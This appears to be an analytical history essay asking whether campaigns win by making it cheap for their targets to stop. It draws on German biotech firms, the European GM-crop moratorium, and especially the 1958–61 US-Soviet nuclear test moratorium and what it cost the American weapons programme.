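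Protest also made returns less certain. Activists filed objections to building permits and took companies to court. When the Green Party joined Hesse's state government in 1985, its environment minister, Joschka Fischer, blocked Hoechst's permits, which a later government restored. Boehringer Mannheim got approval for a plant in Bavaria within months, while Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt. One executive's rule of thumb was that going 50 percent over a drug's development budget cut its total return by 10 percent, but launching a year late cut it by 30 percent.

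The same delay could stop one company and not another. Suppose a new drug would return 100, and a company with a large chemicals business could earn 80 by investing the money there instead. Dropping the drug would cost it 20. If protest delays the launch by a year and cuts the drug's return to 70, the company gains 10 by dropping it. After the same delay, a company that makes only drugs, and whose best alternative would return 50, still loses 20 by dropping it. Protest has lowered the cost of dropping the drug by 30 for both companies, but only the first stops.

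The German companies roughly followed this pattern. Hoechst's board decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in Berkeley the same year, and BASF put its main biotechnology research centre near Boston. All three had large chemicals businesses, and in the late 1980s only 8 to 17 percent of their board members had a background in medicine, pharmacology or biochemistry. At the two Boehringer companies, which specialised in drugs, the figures were 49 and 65 percent. Both continued their work in Germany and launched more successful biotechnology products in the 1990s than the diversified companies did.

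But the two specialists also faced less protest. They were based away from the cities where the movement was strongest, while Hoechst and Bayer were among its main targets. Schering helps to separate the two explanations, because it was in Berlin, a centre of the movement, and was only partly diversified. In the late 1980s it mostly stayed out of commercial biotechnology. After a change of management in 1989 it began selling its chemicals businesses, and in 1990 it bought two American biotechnology companies. It later succeeded with biotechnology products despite continuing local opposition. This suggests that both a company's other options and the strength of the protest against it mattered. But Schering is only one company, and it moved into biotechnology by buying companies abroad as the movement was passing its peak.

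These findings fit the claim that campaigns can make stopping cheaper. They also suggest that campaigns do this most easily where stopping was already fairly cheap, because the companies that gave way had somewhere else to put their money. Those companies mostly moved the work abroad, which could satisfy a movement that wanted the plants out of Frankfurt but not one that wanted the research to end.

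Giving way may also have cost the companies more than their executives expected. Bayer spread its American research, production and marketing across units that had little experience of working together, and neither Bayer nor Hoechst kept the lead it had in the early 1980s. Weber and colleagues attribute part of this to the moves abroad. If they are right, giving way was expensive, and the movement had needed only to make it look cheap to executives in 1988.

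### When to measure the cost

Supermarkets had already turned against GM ingredients when European governments declared their block in June 1999. A cost estimate made that summer therefore can't show whether the halt was cheap from the start or the campaign had made it cheap. We would also need to know what governments and companies expected GM crops to be worth in about 1995, before the letters, the crop-pulling and the television documentaries.

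If those early estimates were already low, stopping was cheap before the campaign, which at most took advantage of that. If they were high but had fallen sharply by 1999, something made stopping cheap in between. If they stayed high and ministers stopped approvals anyway, the strong version is false whichever date we choose.

A fall between the two dates would not prove that the campaign caused it. Early estimates often come from people selling the technology, and Monsanto's forecasts might have collapsed without protest. The United States is a partial check on this, because the same crops continued to spread there. Other events also turned Europeans against GM food. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but The Nation calls it the most powerful cause of the public's loss of faith in governments and food producers. The campaigners made good use of this distrust, which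 they had not created.

The problem is less serious for the nuclear test halt. A campaign can destroy most of a GM soybean's value by putting off buyers, but a new warhead design is just as useful to an army when the public hates it. Protest could make testing more politically damaging, which worried Dulles when he wrote of "moral isolation", but it could hardly reduce what generals expected to learn from a test. A low estimate of military value from 1958 is therefore better evidence that there was little to lose from the start than a low estimate of commercial value from 1999, provided that officials weren't playing down the military value to justify a decision they had already made for political reasons.

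It would also help to compare targets that faced the same pressure but had different amounts to lose. If cost matters as much as the strong version says, only those with little to lose should give in. If campaigns can win even when stopping is expensive, the difference should shrink as pressure grows. European retailers' decisions about GM food and animal feed come close to such a comparison. Most soya and maize goes to animals, so retailers needed far more non-GM grain to exclude GM ingredients from feed than from food, and such large quantities were harder to keep separate. Levidow and Bijman found that by about 2001 retailers in much of Europe had excluded GM ingredients from their own-brand food, but that non-GM feed had become established mainly in Britain and France. This fits the cost explanation, but the pressure over feed was also probably weaker, since shoppers don't eat it themselves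 and the law did not require labels on meat from animals fed GM crops. Tesco still promised to use only non-GM feed, so the higher cost did not stop every retailer from giving in.

Governments also differed in what they thought they had to lose. Tony Blair's government saw biotechnology as part of Britain's economic future, and it faced one of the strongest consumer campaigns in Europe. According to The Nation, it delayed commercial planting of GM crops in Britain for at least three years, but opposed the European moratorium and challenged it as a breach of trade rules. The delay looks like the token concession that a vacillator makes in Luders's account. A minority of governments could block European approvals, so the halt went ahead without Britain's agreement, and campaigners needed to win only in the countries where ministers were readiest to stop.

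## What American officials expected a test halt to cost in 1958

Between March and August 1958, American officials argued in secret about what the country would lose by stopping nuclear tests after Hardtack. They wrote most of their estimates before Eisenhower made his offer on 22 August, so the estimates are better evidence of what officials expected to lose than anything written later. But the estimates conflict, and many of the people who wrote them had a stake in the answer.

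Before 1958 the Eisenhower administration had less need to estimate what the United States would lose by a test halt, because it refused to negotiate about tests on their own. In August 1957 it offered to suspend tests only if countries also stopped making nuclear material for weapons. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, twice proposed separating the two in the following months. Fairchild's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, records that the Joint Chiefs, the country's senior military officers, objected both times. Eisenhower kept the link, apparently because he feared that a separate deal with Moscow would split NATO. But in January 1958 he approved a study of whether anyone could monitor a test halt and what each side would lose by it.

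### The estimates of March and April

The physicist Hans Bethe led the study, with a panel drawn from the Defense Department, the AEC, the CIA and the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Killian. According to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the panel expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of warhead by the end of 1958, with tested designs from 100 to 20,000 pounds. Heavy American warheads were already close to the practical limit of what a bomb of that weight could do, but more tests could greatly improve the light hydrogen warheads needed for Polaris, the navy's planned submarine missile, and for missiles meant to shoot down other missiles. Without tests, the United States also could not develop cheap small battlefield weapons or small "clean"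 ones, which produce less fallout.

The Soviet Union would be behind, but it would probably have warheads for most of its major military needs. Its warheads could also be worse than American ones, pound for pound, and still do their job. Its long-range missiles could carry heavier warheads, it was apparently content with a 1,000-mile missile where the United States wanted 1,500 miles, and its submarine missiles had to fly only half as far as American ones to cover a comparable area. This made it hard to tell how much the American lead mattered. The panel didn't have time to work this out in detail and could not agree whether a halt would leave the United States better or worse off militarily, but it did agree that stopping before the end of Hardtack would be "undesirable and practically not feasible".

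In *Nuclear Testing*, a memorandum of 13 March 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium that covered only tests. They conceded that the United States had more weapons and weapons material than the Soviet Union, and that it could keep this lead until about 1964 under such a moratorium. But they expected a halt to bring, "at the very least", parity in weapons technology. Combined with growing Soviet production and the Soviet Union's ability to strike first, that could leave the United States the weaker of the two. They would accept a halt only as part of a larger agreement that also stopped both countries from making weapons.

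The 1964 date is weak evidence that a halt would hurt the United States. The Chiefs expected the numerical lead to disappear because Soviet factories were producing nuclear material faster and faster, which they could do whether or not anyone tested. A halt could threaten only the technological lead, and the Chiefs' own department doubted that a halt would end that lead sooner. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*, Quarles told Bethe on 21 March that this lead would shrink with or without tests, but more slowly without them.

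Quarles still opposed a halt. He thought warhead comparisons were a poor measure of military strength, because the Soviet Union could make up for a weaker warhead with a larger or more accurate missile, or with more missiles. He listed five research programmes that a halt would abort or severely limit, including work on very high-altitude explosions and on a second generation of long-range missiles. Like the Chiefs, he would accept these losses only in exchange for wider arms control. Bethe's panel decided that such judgements were partly outside its remit and ignored them, so the National Security Council received them separately.

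On 24 March, before the panel had reported, Dulles proposed that Eisenhower announce, as the Hardtack test series opened, that the United States would hold no more tests for about two years after it ended. American intelligence believed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was about to announce a halt of his own. In *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Dulles recorded strong opposition from Quarles, from Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC, and from General Nathan Twining, who chaired the Joint Chiefs. The proposal was abandoned by the end of the meeting.

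In Fairchild's account, Twining argued that stopping tests would not calm anyone, since everybody knew that the American stockpile could already "completely obliterate the Soviet Union". Eisenhower replied that the world's anxiety about tests was itself causing tension, and that the United States would have to accept a suspension sooner or later. Twining was arguing for more tests, but his remark implies that the United States could deter an attack without them.

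Two weeks later, from 8 to 10 April, the science advisers met in Puerto Rico to discuss Bethe's findings. They concluded that a halt would benefit the United States even on technical grounds. According to a later summary by the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959), they expected an agreement to leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, "a position which could not otherwise be maintained". They wanted the agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack.

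The Chiefs responded by questioning the comparison. In *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, Twining told the secretary of defence on 30 April that earlier discussions might have given "undue emphasis" to parity with the Soviet Union or supremacy over it. He thought the United States needed a full range of modern weapons to meet any threat, and that even a completely successful Hardtack would not provide one. Yet seven weeks earlier the Chiefs had themselves argued against a halt by citing the prospect of parity. They questioned the comparison only after the science advisers had used it to argue for a halt, which suggests that their opposition didn't depend on either measure.

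### The freeze argument

The fullest statement of the science advisers' reasoning is a paper that Killian's office wrote in August, while the scientists in Geneva were still discussing detection. Keeny forwarded it to the White House in *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*. Killian's office accepted that more tests would improve American weapons in absolute terms, but argued that they would not improve the country's position relative to the Soviet Union and might worsen it.

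The argument depends on there being a limit to how good a warhead can get. Suppose the best possible design scores 100, American warheads score 90 and Soviet ones 60, and each year of tests lets a country close half of its remaining distance to the limit. After two years the American score is 97.5 and the Soviet score is 90. American weapons have improved, but the lead has shrunk from 30 points to 7.5. More generally, if both countries close a share $r$ of their remaining distance each year, a lead of $D$ falls to

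$$D\,(1-r)^t$$

after $t$ years. If both stop at the start, the lead stays at $D$. The figures are invented, but Bethe's panel expected the same pattern. It thought that endless testing would bring both countries to about the same level in every weight class, and that the Soviet Union would improve faster after 1958 because it was starting from behind.

The August paper adds that a halt at any earlier date would have left the United States with a larger lead than it had by then. It also argues that the United States had little left to gain from tests even in absolute terms. According to the paper, Hardtack had met "essentially all important military requirements", the main obstacle to missile defence was electronics, and more accurate guidance would do more for ballistic missiles than a larger explosion. The strong version depends on this second claim if cost means what a country gives up,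 regardless of its rivals. The claim about the lead would hold even if further tests were very valuable to the United States, as long as they were more valuable to the other side.

A freeze could fail in several ways. The Soviet Union could learn from spies, and Bethe's panel expected it to. It could also secretly test explosions too small for inspectors to detect. Jerome Wiesner, another science adviser, told a meeting in August that at some level under 25 kilotons, the Soviet Union could make more progress than the United States by continuing to test. A ban on only large explosions might therefore help the Soviet Union, which was behind.

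A freeze could also harm the American laboratories more than the Soviet ones. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, warned that halting the American laboratories' work would tend to produce a stalemate with the Soviet Union. Bethe's panel thought how quickly the laboratories declined would depend on how long the halt lasted and whether their staff believed it was permanent. This was one reason Dulles preferred a two-year suspension to a three-year one. The freeze argument is therefore strongest for a short halt, or one that scientists expect to end.

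None of these objections shows that the science advisers were wrong about the lead in warheads, and Quarles agreed with them that it would last longer without tests. His strongest point was that the lead would be worth less than they supposed if the Soviet Union could compensate with bigger missiles.

### Weighing military losses against political ones

Dulles worried more about losing allies than about giving up small advances in weapons. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed a record of his meeting on 26 April with Strauss, Quarles, Killian and four outside advisers on disarmament. He told the group that its reputation as a militaristic nation probably caused the United States to "lose more than we gain from small technical military advances". He warned that the country might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it did something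 within a few months to show that it favoured reducing arms.

Strauss and Quarles disputed both sides of this comparison. Strauss said that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with proven warheads of up to four megatons and the means to deliver them, while the United States had no defence against them. He also doubted that a halt would help much with world opinion, because the goodwill from "Atoms for Peace", an earlier American initiative, had soon faded. Robert Lovett, one of the outside advisers, expected the Soviet Union to reject proper inspection and the United States to be blamed for insisting on it. Killian, by contrast, asked whether the country really needed five more years of tests for marginal improvements.

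The same argument resumed a few days before 10 August, when the United Nations was due to publish a report on radiation. McCone had suggested a compromise that would allow unlimited underground tests, or tests above ground up to a yearly limit on fallout. Dulles said he had liked the idea at first, but it would not satisfy foreign opinion now that scientists were discussing in Geneva how to police a complete halt. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Quarles agreed about the politics but insisted that "we do lose militarily in a test cessation". Dulles did not deny this, and said he regretted having to recommend a halt and accepted that it carried dangers. But he believed that Japan, India and the governments likely to come to power in Britain and Germany would not stand by the United States if it went on testing. He considered the danger of being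 "isolated, encircled and strangled" greater than that of a massive atomic attack, "so long as we retain our retaliatory power".

This exchange fits the weak version better than the strong one. Dulles recommended a halt because he thought continued testing would do more harm than stopping, but he did not first establish that stopping would do little harm. Quarles's conduct is even better evidence. In mid-August he told Eisenhower that military considerations weighed heavily against a halt, but that he would support one if "international political factors" proved decisive, as he thought they might. He had not lowered his estimate of the military loss. Fairchild reports that the Joint Chiefs did not change theirs either, and that Twining privately called the 22 August offer the worst mistake Eisenhower had ever made.

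The State Department's own case for a halt also put politics first. In *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter*, Herter sent Killian a staff paper listing several benefits of a suspension, including that it "could freeze our present weapons advantage", get inspectors into the Soviet Union, and discourage other countries from building bombs. The most important benefit, according to the paper, was that a halt would counter the image of a militaristic United States.

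But the halt doesn't refute the strong version, because nobody at these meetings suggested that it would leave the United States unable to deter an attack. Dulles made his comparison on the condition that the country kept its power to retaliate. A test halt left that power in place, so he never had to say what he would have recommended otherwise. The officials were choosing between political isolation and giving up better warheads, which is much easier than choosing between isolation and giving up the deterrent itself.

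Eisenhower made the decision, and he had probably thought for some time that a test halt would do the United States little harm. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, he told Strauss in August 1956 that the country could safely accept a test ban, because the physicist Isidor Rabi had told him that American weapons were superior. He therefore did not invent this view in 1958 to excuse a political decision. But he continued testing for two more years, so the belief alone had not been enough to make him order a halt. By August 1958 he was weighing his scientists' advice alongside Dulles's warnings, the Soviet announcement and the Geneva talks. The papers don't show how much each of these mattered to him.

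### Tests before the deadline

The administration added tests before the halt began, as Eisenhower had suggested in the July conversation that Greene recorded. The Pacific part of Hardtack consisted of 34 nuclear tests and one safety test. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (McCone)*, McCone (1958) then asked Eisenhower to approve a second phase of shots in Nevada. Eisenhower approved it on 29 August, a week after he had publicly offered to stop testing. This phase, Hardtack II, consisted of 37 shots in September and October.

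In the same weeks the United States carried out Project Argus, a set of explosions about 300 miles above the South Atlantic. Argus reduced what the United States would lose by stopping, because high-altitude explosions were on Quarles's list of work that a halt would cut short. A scientist had proposed Argus in January, and planning took place in April and May, so it was not a response to the coming halt.

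The extra tests seem to have been useful but not essential. AEC commissioner Willard Libby did not want to go on record as approving them, because the weapons laboratories had not yet analysed all the data from earlier tests. In late August the Defense Department could have pressed for a large test in the Pacific but did not, because it did not rank the improvement very high. Goodpaster noted in *Memorandum of Conference with the President* that Eisenhower thought it was a bad time for such a test and told McCone to build the weapon and stockpile it anyway.

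The administration added tests when it already expected a halt, so the fact that stopping in October did little harm to weapons work can't by itself explain why Eisenhower made the offer in August. But if the weapons agencies had urgently needed more tests in July, they would probably have pushed harder for a large addition while they could still get it. Their restraint suggests that a halt would have done fairly little harm even without the added tests, at least for the next year or two. The Defense Department had longer-term plans for anti-missile warheads and later generations of missiles, which a few weeks of extra tests could not complete.

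Hardtack II had the unwanted effect of making a permanent ban more difficult to agree on. Its underground explosions proved harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had assumed.

### Missiles, Britain and France

American officials also considered a ban on testing long-range missiles that spring, but no ban resulted. The United States was behind in missiles. The Soviet Union had announced a successful intercontinental missile flight in August 1957, before the United States had managed one.

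*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) circulated a technical study of a missile test ban for the council's meeting on 3 April. The study found that a complete ban on launching large rockets could be fully monitored and would freeze missile development near its current state. Stations outside the Soviet bloc might be enough to detect launches with near certainty. A nuclear test ban would be much harder to police, and Bethe's panel wanted about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China. If officials had chosen by ease of inspection, the missile ban would have been the better candidate. But if the Soviet Union already had a working intercontinental missile when the ban began, it could keep building them.

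Dulles told the 26 April meeting that stopping missile tests soon might leave the Soviet Union with operational missiles and the United States without any. He wanted to shelve the idea because he thought the possible loss to national security outweighed the psychological gain. Dulles and Killian both favoured halting tests where the United States led and opposed halting them where it trailed, which is strong evidence that its position relative to the Soviet Union mattered to them.

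The comparison is weaker evidence about the strong version, because nuclear and missile tests did not face the same pressure. Missile tests spread no fallout, and continuing them did the United States less harm abroad. Dulles again weighed the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing, which fits the weak version. Killian's committee was also very worried that the Soviet Union might soon stop its missile tests and call on the United States to follow. It thought that if the United States acted quickly on nuclear tests, Moscow would find it harder to demand a halt to both. A halt in nuclear tests could therefore help protect the missile tests that the United States was least willing to give up.

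Britain had run fewer tests than the United States, and its government did not feel able to stop without the results of American tests. American law restricted the sharing of such information until 2 July 1958, when an amendment allowed the government to give allies more weapons information. In August, Macmillan wrote in *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower* that Britain had spent twelve years developing nuclear weapons, and that the work would be wasted unless it could make its warheads lighter and less vulnerable. He could agree to a suspension "with a clear conscience" if Eisenhower could promise the American information that Britain would otherwise have to get for itself.

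Eisenhower gave the assurance. Timing was also a difficulty, because Macmillan had warned him that the British test series would not finish before mid-October. In *Message From Macmillan to John Foster Dulles*, Macmillan then thanked the Americans for accommodating him on the starting date and agreed to join the halt.

This is probably the best support for the strong version in the 1958 papers. Macmillan named the loss that kept him from accepting a halt, the United States removed most of it, and he agreed. He had reason to exaggerate because he was bargaining for information that Britain had long wanted. He also told Dulles that he was not simply trying to protect the British weapons programme, and that he feared giving up tests before the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors on its territory. But Britain was already demanding American data in April, and Macmillan pressed the demand until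 he had a clear answer. His case also shows that a halt which would set one government back badly can become much easier for it to accept if another government makes up the loss.

These papers contain no comparable offer to France, which did not join the halt. France had no bomb and was working hard to get one, so a halt would have left it without a tested weapon, while the United States would have kept a large arsenal and forgone improvements to it. The State Department's paper counted holding back new nuclear powers as an advantage of a halt, but for France this would have been a disadvantage. In August, Dulles doubted that France would join, and Macmillan was worried about the French even as he agreed to stop. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, while the other three countries were refraining from tests.

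### Why the Soviet Union stopped first

The Soviet decision to stop testing is harder to explain. Moscow announced on 31 March 1958 that it was stopping, seven months before the American halt began. At the time it had fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and, by American estimates, worse warheads in nearly every weight class. If a halt froze the American lead, Moscow had reason to refuse one until it had caught up.

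The Soviet Union gave up very little at first by announcing a halt. The Office of the Historian notes that Eisenhower complained in his reply that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity". It had fresh results to study, and it reserved the right to resume if the other powers went on testing. Hardtack was about to begin, so Khrushchev could expect to have that excuse within weeks. Fairchild records that he used it on 30 August and that Soviet tests started again on 30 September. Countries also need time between test series, and American laboratories spent about two years preparing for each one in the Pacific. The Soviet Union may therefore have given up hardly any tests that it was ready to carry out in the six months before it resumed.

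That can't explain the longer halt. After two more explosions in early November, the Soviet Union apparently did not test again until September 1961. It was behind in warheads at the time, which counts against the idea that only the leader in a race will agree to stop.

Soviet leaders may not have thought they were behind in any way that mattered. They had larger missiles, so they had less need for light warheads, and Bethe's panel expected Soviet weapons to meet most of the country's major needs by the end of 1958. In August, McCone said that in his experience the Soviet Union refused to discuss anything in which it was behind and hoped to catch up. For instance, it would not discuss a halt to the production of nuclear material, which would have locked in the larger American stockpile. By McCone's reasoning, its readiness to stop tests suggests that it did not mind freezing warhead technology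 where it stood.

Each government refused to stop an activity in which it was behind. The United States would not stop testing missiles, and the Soviet Union would not stop producing bomb material. Each accepted a halt only in an activity it thought it could safely stop. Both could think this about nuclear tests, because the Americans were considering their lead in warheads, while Soviet leaders could consider whether their own warheads were good enough. On this reading, the Soviet halt fits the strong version if we measure what the Soviet Union gave up in absolute terms, but not if we measure it relative to the United States.

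Another possibility is that Moscow accepted a military loss in exchange for a political gain. American officials thought the Soviet Union was gaining politically from the issue. Fairchild calls the March announcement a propaganda coup, and Dulles thought it increased the pressure on the United States and its allies. The State Department also believed that the Soviet Union was increasingly worried about other countries acquiring nuclear weapons. If these benefits persuaded Khrushchev, the Soviet halt supports the weak version. Protest in the West would have helped bring about the halt by creating an audience that Moscow wanted to win over, although no campaign in the Soviet Union could have forced Khrushchev to stop.

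These American papers don't establish what Khrushchev expected to lose. American officials were estimating Soviet warheads from a distance, and the Joint Chiefs admitted in March that they had no specific intelligence on Soviet designs. Officials were more confident about how a Soviet halt would end. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and the secretary of state's brother, told the August meeting that the Soviet Union would not cheat if it ran a substantial risk of being caught, but would either keep the agreement or find an excuse to denounce it.

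## What the test halt left running, and what it turned out to cost

The halt covered nuclear explosions and little else. The United States could keep building warheads to designs it had already tested, along with the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. Anything it could learn only from a nuclear explosion had to wait, and some of that turned out to be more urgent than officials had expected.

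### An arsenal that tripled

The American stockpile grew from 7,345 warheads in 1958 to 22,229 in 1961, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

| Year | Warheads in stockpile | Built | Retired | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 7,345 | 2,619 | 817 | 17,304 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 7,088 | 2,135 | 19,055 |
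| 1960 | 18,638 | 7,178 | 838 | 20,491 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 5,162 | 1,571 | 10,948 |

From 1945 to 1958 the United States built 9,287 warheads. In the next three years it built 19,428. The stockpile grew by about 5,000 warheads a year during the halt and about 1,500 a year after tests resumed. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration. The halt did nothing to prevent the surge, though it probably didn't cause it either, since production on that scale takes years to arrange.

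The arsenal's destructive power did not grow as much as its number of warheads. Its total yield was 37 percent lower in 1961 than in 1958, and the average yield per warhead fell from about 2.4 megatons to 0.5. Both fell most likely because the United States was retiring its largest bombs while adding thousands of smaller weapons.

Moscow has not published a comparable series. When Washington released more figures in 2010, officials hoped that Russia and China would do the same. That July, Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) reported that only Britain had responded. Official figures therefore can't show whether the American lead in numbers grew or shrank during the halt.

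The surge fits the prediction that governments agree to narrow halts and carry on with what they value most. But until 1958 the United States had wanted a wider halt that would also stop the production of nuclear material for weapons. American officials may have demanded this because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. If they were sincere, the halt was narrow partly because the Soviet Union wanted it to be.

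Weapons research continued too. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes how the weapons laboratories moved test staff to related work. Some worked on nuclear rocket engines or on ways to detect other countries' tests. Others joined Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging harbours. Ogle, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped run the Pacific tests, interviewed more than 70 of the people involved.

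### Warheads that might not be safe

A nuclear weapon uses ordinary high explosive to start the nuclear explosion. A fire or plane crash might set off that explosive at a single point. A warhead is one-point safe if such an accident produces no significant nuclear yield.

Most early weapons were safe because their designers kept the nuclear material wholly or partly separate from the explosive. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, explain that this became difficult, and sometimes impossible, with the smaller, more efficient designs that arrived in 1955. Computers could not yet predict how the new designs would behave in an accident, so only a nuclear test could show whether one was safe. More than a third of the 29 tests Los Alamos ran on such designs from 1955 to 1957 were safety tests.

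Safety was also the main purpose of Hardtack II, the test series Eisenhower added in the last weeks before the halt. Thorn and Westervelt call it only partly successful. Some designs appeared to pass and others did not, and nobody knew why.

With no more tests to prepare, designers had time to study these results. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that the outcome of an accident seemed to depend heavily on where in the explosive the detonation began. A design could therefore pass one safety test and still be dangerous. Their finding cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military stopped production in some cases and severely restricted how crews handled the weapons.

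One remedy was to redesign the warheads, but proving a new design normally required a nuclear test. The other was to fit a mechanical device that prevented a nuclear explosion until someone armed the weapon. Designers disliked such devices, and in some important cases they could not use them.

Los Alamos proposed to learn what it could from hydronuclear experiments, which combine high explosive with far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. It did so on 26 August 1959, the day Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of the year. He approved the experiments after McCone assured him that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and the government decided that they were "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos ran 35 of them in secret from January 1960. The largest released the equivalent of 0.4 pounds of explosive. Livermore, the other laboratory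 that designed warheads, ran a smaller number in Nevada.

The experiments answered the most urgent safety questions by April 1960, but they could not show whether a safer warhead would still work. For one weapon this did not matter, because a safer version had happened to go through a full test before the halt, and the military could convert the weapons it already had. In 1966 a bomber carrying weapons of this type crashed at Palomares in Spain. The explosive in at least one of them detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the change had made a significant nuclear yield in such an accident over a thousand times less likely. Another weapon had no tested alternative, and it was not available until well after tests resumed.

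The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, relied on a mechanical safety device that later proved unreliable. If the device stuck in the safe position, the warhead would not explode. In 1958 officials had argued about losing somewhat better warheads, but a fault of this kind could weaken the American deterrent more, because Polaris was supposed to survive a Soviet first strike and retaliate.

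The halt delayed some of the repairs, but it did not make any of these warheads unsafe. Four suspect systems had entered service before the halt or as it began, and designers might have taken longer to find the problem if they had been busy with new tests.

By September 1959 Eisenhower knew that some American warheads might be dangerous, which was a stronger reason to resume tests than any he had heard the year before. He kept the halt but narrowed its scope to allow the experiments. This counts against the strong version, because the disadvantages of stopping had grown. It doesn't refute that version, though, because the experiments offered a way to reduce those disadvantages without a full test.

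In March 1960, Eisenhower still did not see how a short halt could hurt the United States. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records a discussion of a further moratorium, of one or two years, on underground tests too small to detect reliably. McCone called this a mistake, and a Defense Department official objected that the Soviets could secretly test small weapons and use the results to build larger ones. Eisenhower replied that the Soviets would run a great risk of being caught, and that the United States was preparing tunnels so that it could test if they cheated. He would not accept a moratorium of four or five years.

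### The loss of readiness

In August 1958 Eisenhower told the AEC and the Defense Department to stay able to test. They largely managed this in Nevada, but not in the Pacific, where the United States carried out its largest explosions.

A series of tests in the Pacific required ships, aircraft and a staff to coordinate hundreds of experiments. Task Group 7.1, the scientific group that had done this work for more than ten years, closed on 31 August 1959. Ogle thinks the closure was possibly the most serious step in the decline of America's ability to test in the atmosphere. Army personnel at Eniwetok, the main Pacific site, fell from 1,000 at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later. By then, Ogle writes, the site was turning into "an almost useless piece of real estate". In late 1959 the secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, ordered all preparations for weapons tests to stop.

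The halt did not require any of this. Eisenhower wanted to cut the federal budget, and the Defense Department was reorganising. Planners also expected public fear of fallout to rule out atmospheric tests even if underground ones resumed. To that extent, the fear that helped bring about the halt also made it harder to reverse. But the United States later used Christmas Island instead, and Ogle sees no clear sign that keeping Eniwetok open would have produced more information or allowed tests to start sooner.

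The laboratories lost less. A Los Alamos group nearly lost its ability to take one of the most important measurements in a test, but most of the experienced staff stayed. By August 1961 Nevada had eight or ten sites that could take a full-scale explosion. The AEC had paid for them as readiness work, research on detecting tests, or studies of weapons effects. Ogle complains that the AEC spent the money on tunnels when weapons developers needed vertical holes.

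These preparations allowed the United States to resume testing underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed. The AEC told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than collecting data. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that his senior staff unanimously thought the procedure "appears insane". The AEC expected each underground test to cost $2 million to $4 million.

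Atmospheric tests took much longer to resume. Kennedy approved planning for them on 10 October 1961, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic*, and on 24 April 1962 he ordered them to begin, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that most people with experience of such tests had moved to other jobs and the commander had to recall them. The high-altitude tests went worst. In July a rocket burned on its launch pad at Johnston Island and contaminated the pad with plutonium. The test it was meant for succeeded only in October, on the fourth attempt.

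The halt was only partly to blame for this. Kennedy was reluctant to test in the atmosphere and took more than a month even to approve planning. Rockets also failed often in those years, including when their crews had not recently paused nuclear testing.

The Soviet Union restarted much faster. The foreword to Ogle's history describes a carefully prepared programme of 45 explosions in 65 days. Both countries had stopped for almost three years, but only the Soviet Union was ready to resume on a large scale. This weakens the science advisers' argument that a halt would preserve the American lead. They were mainly comparing warheads, and a lead in warheads matters less if the other side can start testing again months earlier.

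The Joint Chiefs drew that lesson in 1963, when they insisted that the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests come with a promise to stay ready to resume the banned tests. The readiness programme had lapsed by 1975.

### How expensive the halt became

Weapons scientists later argued that the halt had been dangerous. Four of Ogle's colleagues, who finished his history after he died, claim in their epilogue that a large fraction of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if tests had not resumed. They quote Thorn as saying that Los Alamos certified some weapons without testing them during the halt, and that some of these failed when it tested them afterwards. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) write that a third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 needed further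 nuclear tests to resolve problems. They also cite the halt as evidence that designers' expertise can fade within three to five years.

All these writers had a stake in testing, and they wrote in the mid-1980s, when members of Congress were considering tighter limits on it. Westervelt wrote the account of the hydronuclear experiments and co-wrote the epilogue with three others, so the two sources are not independent. Miller and colleagues concede that experts fixed most problems with stockpiled weapons without nuclear tests. The epilogue's worst case assumes a halt twice as long as the real one. Still, the safety problem of 1959 is hard to dismiss, because the military stopped production over it at the time.

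The halt therefore seems to have set back the US weapons programme fairly little, though more than Eisenhower had reason to expect in August 1958. The United States kept its deterrent and tripled its stockpile. But it had to live for a time with warheads of doubtful safety, wait longer for at least one new weapon, and rebuild its Pacific test organisation. These problems appeared too late to count against the strong version as an explanation of why the halt began. Most of them grew with time, however, so the small setback over three years is poor evidence that a ten-year halt would have done little damage to the programme.

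### Whether rising costs ended it

In the summer of 1961 Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the United States needed to resume tests. In its July draft report, the panel found no test so urgent that a delay in deciding would be critical, and advised Kennedy to decide on political grounds. It also warned that it would be technically unwise to extend the halt for as long as it had already lasted. The panel therefore saw the technical disadvantage of not testing as growing but not yet serious.

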